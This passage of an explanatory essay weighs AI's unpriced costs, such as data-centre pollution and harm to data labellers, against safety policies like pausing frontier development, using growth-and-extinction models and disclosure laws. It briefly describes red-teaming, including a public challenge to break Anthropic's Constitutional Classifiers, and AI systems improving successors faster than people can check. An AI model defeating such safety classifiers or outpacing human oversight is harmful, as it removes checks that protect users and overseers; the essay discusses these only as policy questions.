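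Under liability, a company pays after someone proves it caused harm. This gives the company a reason to prevent harm, and nobody has to estimate the harm in advance. But in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal scholar Steven Shavell pointed out that liability works badly when the company can't pay for the harm or is unlikely to face a lawsuit. Sama's liquidation is an example of the first problem, and fine-particle pollution is an example of the second. A model can estimate that a data centre's pollution causes 11 deaths a year, but no family can prove that their relative's death was one of them.

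Liability is therefore a much better remedy for trauma at work than for air pollution, provided workers can sue the client as well as the contractor. But it is slow, as the Kenyan moderators' cases have been. Requiring clients to pay for counselling during the work would help workers sooner, and some might never need to sue.

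## Safety and governance decisions with the omitted costs included

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to make models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed that after developing a much stronger model, a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends partly on its cost, and estimates of that cost usually leave out the inputs that AI companies don't pay for.

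### How long the delays would be

Amodei opposes stopping altogether. He argues that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits are too great to give up. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

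*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. Research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker, and this limits the delay.

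Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This is weak confirmation, because both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

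The group itself wants a far longer slowdown. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### The cost of a four-month delay

The basic calculation is simple:

cost of delay = length of delay × net benefit lost per year

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to release AI systems that anyone can download, also calculates the loss from delay as a yearly amount multiplied by the length of the wait. The yearly amount is hard to estimate. People keep the AI they already have during a delay, so they lose only what the postponed systems would have added.

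*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys to make a rough estimate of how much generative AI is worth to American users beyond what they pay for it. The estimate rose from $116 billion a year in July 2025 to $172 billion a year in March 2026. About $25 billion of the $56 billion increase came from 17 million more users, and the rest from users valuing the tools more. Users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, but the median was $11.40, so a minority who value it very highly account for most of the total.

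Suppose a 126-day delay keeps all of America's planned data centres switched off. Muller estimates that they would cause $20.8 billion in pollution damage a year, which is $7.2 billion over 126 days. The table subtracts this $7.2 billion from the cost of the delay.

| Yearly benefit of the postponed AI, after private costs | Cost of delay, ignoring pollution | Cost of delay, counting pollution | Overstatement |
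|---|---|---|---|
| $31 billion (0.1% of American GDP) | $10.6 billion | $3.5 billion | About 210% |
| $56 billion (the recent rise in value to users) | $19.3 billion | $12.2 billion | 59% |
| $154 billion (0.5% of GDP) | $53.2 billion | $46.0 billion | 16% |
| $3.1 trillion (10% of GDP) | $1,063 billion | $1,056 billion | 0.7% |

Leaving out pollution makes a delay look three times as expensive as it is if AI adds little to the economy, but makes too little difference to matter if AI adds 10% to GDP. A longer delay raises the dollar figures but not the percentages, as long as the yearly amounts stay the same.

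The last row assumes that data centres are the only source of extra pollution in an economy enriched by AI. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, drop that assumption by adding AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and including emissions from the extra goods and machines that a richer economy produces. With today's weak climate policies, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains if AI resembles earlier information technology, and about a quarter if it resembles a new industrial revolution. Ignoring those costs would therefore overstate the benefit lost to a long delay by 25% to 33%. With the best possible carbon tax, climate costs cancel only 1% to 4% of the gains.

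The correction also applies only if the delay reduces pollution, and Amodei's waiting period probably wouldn't. The chips would keep running an older model to do the research, so the power stations would burn about as much fuel as before. An assessor should therefore subtract the avoided pollution from the cost of a ban on new data centres, but usually not from the cost of a waiting period.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a slower path with the same feature. An AI company delays its original development schedule and first puts all its computing power into safety research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late has four times as much. It can then develop its models at the planned pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to serve customers or continue the safety research.

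In a scenario where safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These probabilities are the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than measure it. Total computing power grows just as fast under the plan, and people living near the power stations would gain nothing from the slowdown.

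### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Developers don't bear the full cost of catastrophic risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives an example in which the last unit of AI capacity costs 0.200 to install, in the model's units, but benefits society by only 0.141. Companies build it anyway because their earnings from it cover the cost. Human welfare would be highest with 14% less capacity. The result depends on the set-up, and a version with two industries can favour expansion instead.

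The economist Charles Jones asks how much of this risk is worth taking. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption per person by a rate *g* each year but carries a yearly probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. It should continue as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is currently about 6. It rises as people get richer, because more possessions add less and less to a life while dying still costs all of it. Beyond some level of wealth, further growth is no longer worth the risk.

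In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk:

1. Society continues until *v* reaches 10, because 1% × 10 = 10%.
2. Suppose that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, an assumption economists call log utility. Then *v* rises by the natural logarithm of the increase in consumption. For *v* to rise by 4, consumption has to grow about 55-fold.
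3. At 10% a year, that takes 40 years.
4. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%.

Society thus accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, as in Jones's *γ* = 2, a standard alternative, society stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%.

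Pollution, injuries and other omitted costs would mainly reduce *g*, since part of the growth goes to offset harm. This table shows the example's results with different reductions in *g*.

| Share of growth lost to omitted costs | Log utility: years of use | Log utility: extinction risk accepted | *γ* = 2: years of use | *γ* = 2: extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
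| 5% | 37 | 31% | 4.3 | 4% |
| 25% | 20 | 18% | 2.6 | 3% |
| 40% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In Jones's model, omitted costs that cause a 5% loss hardly matter, but a 25% loss, about the size of Ye and colleagues' worse case, halves the time under log utility.

The probability of catastrophe, *δ*, still matters more than the omitted costs in most cases because it is so much more uncertain. Losing a quarter of the growth lowers the acceptable extinction risk by the same amount as raising *δ* from 1% to 1.33%, and nobody knows *δ* that precisely. Jones calls his values of 1% and 2% "completely made up". In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and individual estimates ranged from almost nothing to near certainty.

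The number of deaths at stake also differs greatly. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths in the US alone, while Muller's figures imply about 460 deaths a year from the air pollution caused by generating electricity for data centres.

Jones's second model includes ordinary deaths and assumes that AI carries a one-time risk. It calculates the largest risk society should accept, which is 4.9% with *γ* = 2 and 10% growth. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the limit rises to 29%, because longer lives are a much closer substitute for the lives at risk than extra consumption is. The 460 pollution deaths would raise the American death rate by 0.00014 percentage points and leave the 29% limit practically unchanged.

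In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the lifesaving argument much further. He considers only people alive today and supposes that superintelligence could extend their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the choice were between launching at once and never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97%. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence prevented nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a 126-day delay would lead to about 21 million more deaths. No plausible correction for input costs could change that result. But assuming such an immediate effect is extreme, since new treatments need factories and clinics. Even Bostrom often favours a brief pause just before full deployment, when safety work may be most useful.

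The simple models also leave out what people could do with the extra time. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, which is essentially Amodei's argument. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows for pauses and for growth without AI. After Houlden corrected an error in the code, its results supported a pause under some assumptions.

### Labour in safety budgets

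Leaving out costs can also make safety work look cheaper than it is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a rough formula for the share of income worth spending, which multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the risk and the value of life. Jones supposes that spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01%, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP, or about $550 billion a year for the US. Under its main assumptions, the full model gives 15.8%.

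These results depend on how much protection a dollar buys. A company will overestimate this amount if the people who label abuse, moderate content or test its models bear part of the cost themselves, as the Kenyan workers who labelled text for ChatGPT's safety filter probably did.

Counting the labellers' injuries is unlikely to change whether a company should have a filter, because even the high estimate of their cost is tiny beside an AI company's budget. It can change how the company builds the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human labels cost $150,000 and equally good machine-made labels cost $200,000. If reading the material also does $100,000 of harm to the workers, the human labels cost $250,000 in total, $50,000 more than the machine-made ones.

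#### The wellbeing of red-teamers

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully so that developers can fix its weaknesses. Besides reading disturbing text, red-teamers have to think up abusive requests and hold conversations while pretending to be, for example, a violent extremist.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Sachin Pendse and colleagues argue that this role-playing can cause mental harm of its own. They compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and suggest borrowing those professions' protections, such as routines for stepping out of a role. The paper makes a good case for taking precautions, but comparisons with other jobs can't establish how many red-teamers fall ill.

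The direct evidence on red-teamers' wellbeing is more reassuring. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes nearly 39,000 attacks on language models by 324 American crowdworkers. The researchers warned the workers about the content and let them avoid topics that upset them. In a wellbeing survey, participants generally said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. But the employer ran the survey, people who disliked the work could leave, and short tasks differ from months of full-time testing. No long-term study seems to have compared red-teamers' health with that of similar workers.

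Some red-teaming is also unpaid. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a safety system called Constitutional Classifiers. Over five days 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and the company paid a total of $55,000 to the four who passed every level. That averages about $15 per hour worked, though the other 335 people received nothing. At the median rate of $50 per hour that AITraining.jobs found in job advertisements, the same hours would have cost $185,000. Many participants probably took part for fun or to build a reputation, so the difference doesn't measure harm. But a company that wanted the same testing every week couldn't count on volunteers.

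#### How far models replace human labellers

Models now do much of the simple labelling work. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than crowdworkers, for less than a third of a cent per label. Even at ten times that price, a model could label 93,000 passages, about as many as in the Kenyan project, for under $3,000.

Developers have also automated part of safety training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of principles and had it judge which of two answers was less harmful. Its judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still judged which answers were helpful. The later Constitutional Classifiers learned from examples that models had written and labelled.

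People still do the work that is hardest to automate. Before the public test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the classifiers so that Anthropic could learn whether people could defeat them. People also have to check the automated labels, especially in borderline cases and in languages that models handle less well. Automation reduces the number of people exposed to violent material, but it also takes away work that some labellers wanted to keep, and those who remain may spend more of their day on the worst material.

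### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rules. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documents covering the model's known or estimated energy use and the origin of its training data. The EU's AI Office can request these documents, but the public can't. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, large companies are to list the top 10% of the website domains they copied from, ranked by the amount of content taken.

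The voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, fills in some details. On its documentation form, companies report the electricity used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the "methods and resources" used to label data. The form has no questions about how many people did the labelling, what they earned, or whether anyone became ill. Under the code, evaluators of the models that pose the greatest risks need enough skill, time and computing power, requirements that protect the quality of the testing more than the testers' health.

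American state laws address catastrophic risk and training data separately. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. California's AB 2013 covers training data.

| | Energy | Data sources | Data workers |
|---|---|---|---|
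| EU AI Act and code of practice | Energy used in training, for regulators only | Details for regulators and a public summary | Labelling methods, for regulators only |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California AB 2013 | Nothing | Public summary, including whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Types of label, but not who made them |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

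None of these laws requires a developer to disclose data workers' pay or injuries, even to a regulator. Therefore, a buyer can read a developer's plan for preventing a catastrophe without learning whether the people who tested the model had access to a counsellor.

### What an assessor still can't calculate

An outside assessor can't look up how much electricity most frontier models took to train, or where and when they used it. The EU's figure for training electricity isn't public, and it wouldn't be enough if it were, because the damage from a megawatt-hour depends heavily on which power station generated it. The figure also leaves out the electricity the model will use to serve customers, which may exceed the amount used in training.

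To estimate injuries, the assessor would need follow-up health checks on the people who read violent material, and developers could arrange these cheaply through their contractors. The loss of public writing is harder to price because nobody can observe the answers programmers would have posted if they had not asked a chatbot.

For a slowdown, the assessor would also need to predict which data centres companies would not build and what the postponed models would have been worth. The result depends most on how much an extra month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, which Gan points out nobody has measured. Better disclosure would not provide that number, though experience with real delays might eventually narrow the range of estimates.

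### Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter ignored harm already happening, including worker exploitation and "massive data theft". That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The critics worried that public attention is limited, and that AI companies would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than their contractors' wages.

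*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and were then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

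The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim. But people can easily worry about two things at once, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The experiments can't show whether a year of hearings on superintelligence leaves less time for a bill on data workers.

California's record shows why this is difficult to settle. In autumn 2025 its governor signed SB 53 and, within weeks, vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use. A critic could see this as evidence of competition, but the governor might have vetoed the water bill even without SB 53, and AB 2013 had passed a year earlier.

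### One assessment or two

The best reason to keep the assessments separate is that catastrophic risk would make up almost all of a combined total. At $10 million a life, a 1% chance of killing every American counts as a loss of $34 trillion. Muller's estimate of all the pollution damage from American data centres is $24.6 billion a year, less than a thousandth of that. Adding the two would combine a figure based on emissions records with one based largely on guesswork, and raising the guess from 1% to 1.1% would add more to the total than all the pollution damage. Gan avoids this by reporting lost services and the chance of catastrophe side by side, without converting one into the other.

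Separate assessments also make it harder to cite a very large stake to excuse a harm that a company could cheaply prevent. For example, even if the American military relies on Grok, as xAI says, the company could run its computers on a cleaner power source than the gas turbines in Mississippi.

It makes sense to assess AI's safety risks together with its pollution and its effects on workers, because the same decisions affect all three. A ban on new data centres would reduce pollution and slow AI development, while a rule requiring more red-teaming would reduce risk and expose more people to disturbing material. If one office assesses the risk and another the pollution and labour, each may miss some of a policy's effects. Faivre and Cen list both utility bills and catastrophic risk among AI's external costs, and note that a tax on the industry could pay for the specialists regulators need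 to oversee it.

An agency could assess catastrophic risks and AI's unpriced costs with the same methods, including the same value of life. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to distant generations.

A single assessment with separate totals is probably most practical. For a proposed waiting period, it would estimate the change in catastrophic risk, the services customers would lose, and any change in pollution or injuries. The risk estimate should usually determine how fast to develop AI. It has little bearing on whether a data centre needs cleaner power or a red-teamer needs a counsellor, since providing these wouldn't noticeably slow safety research.
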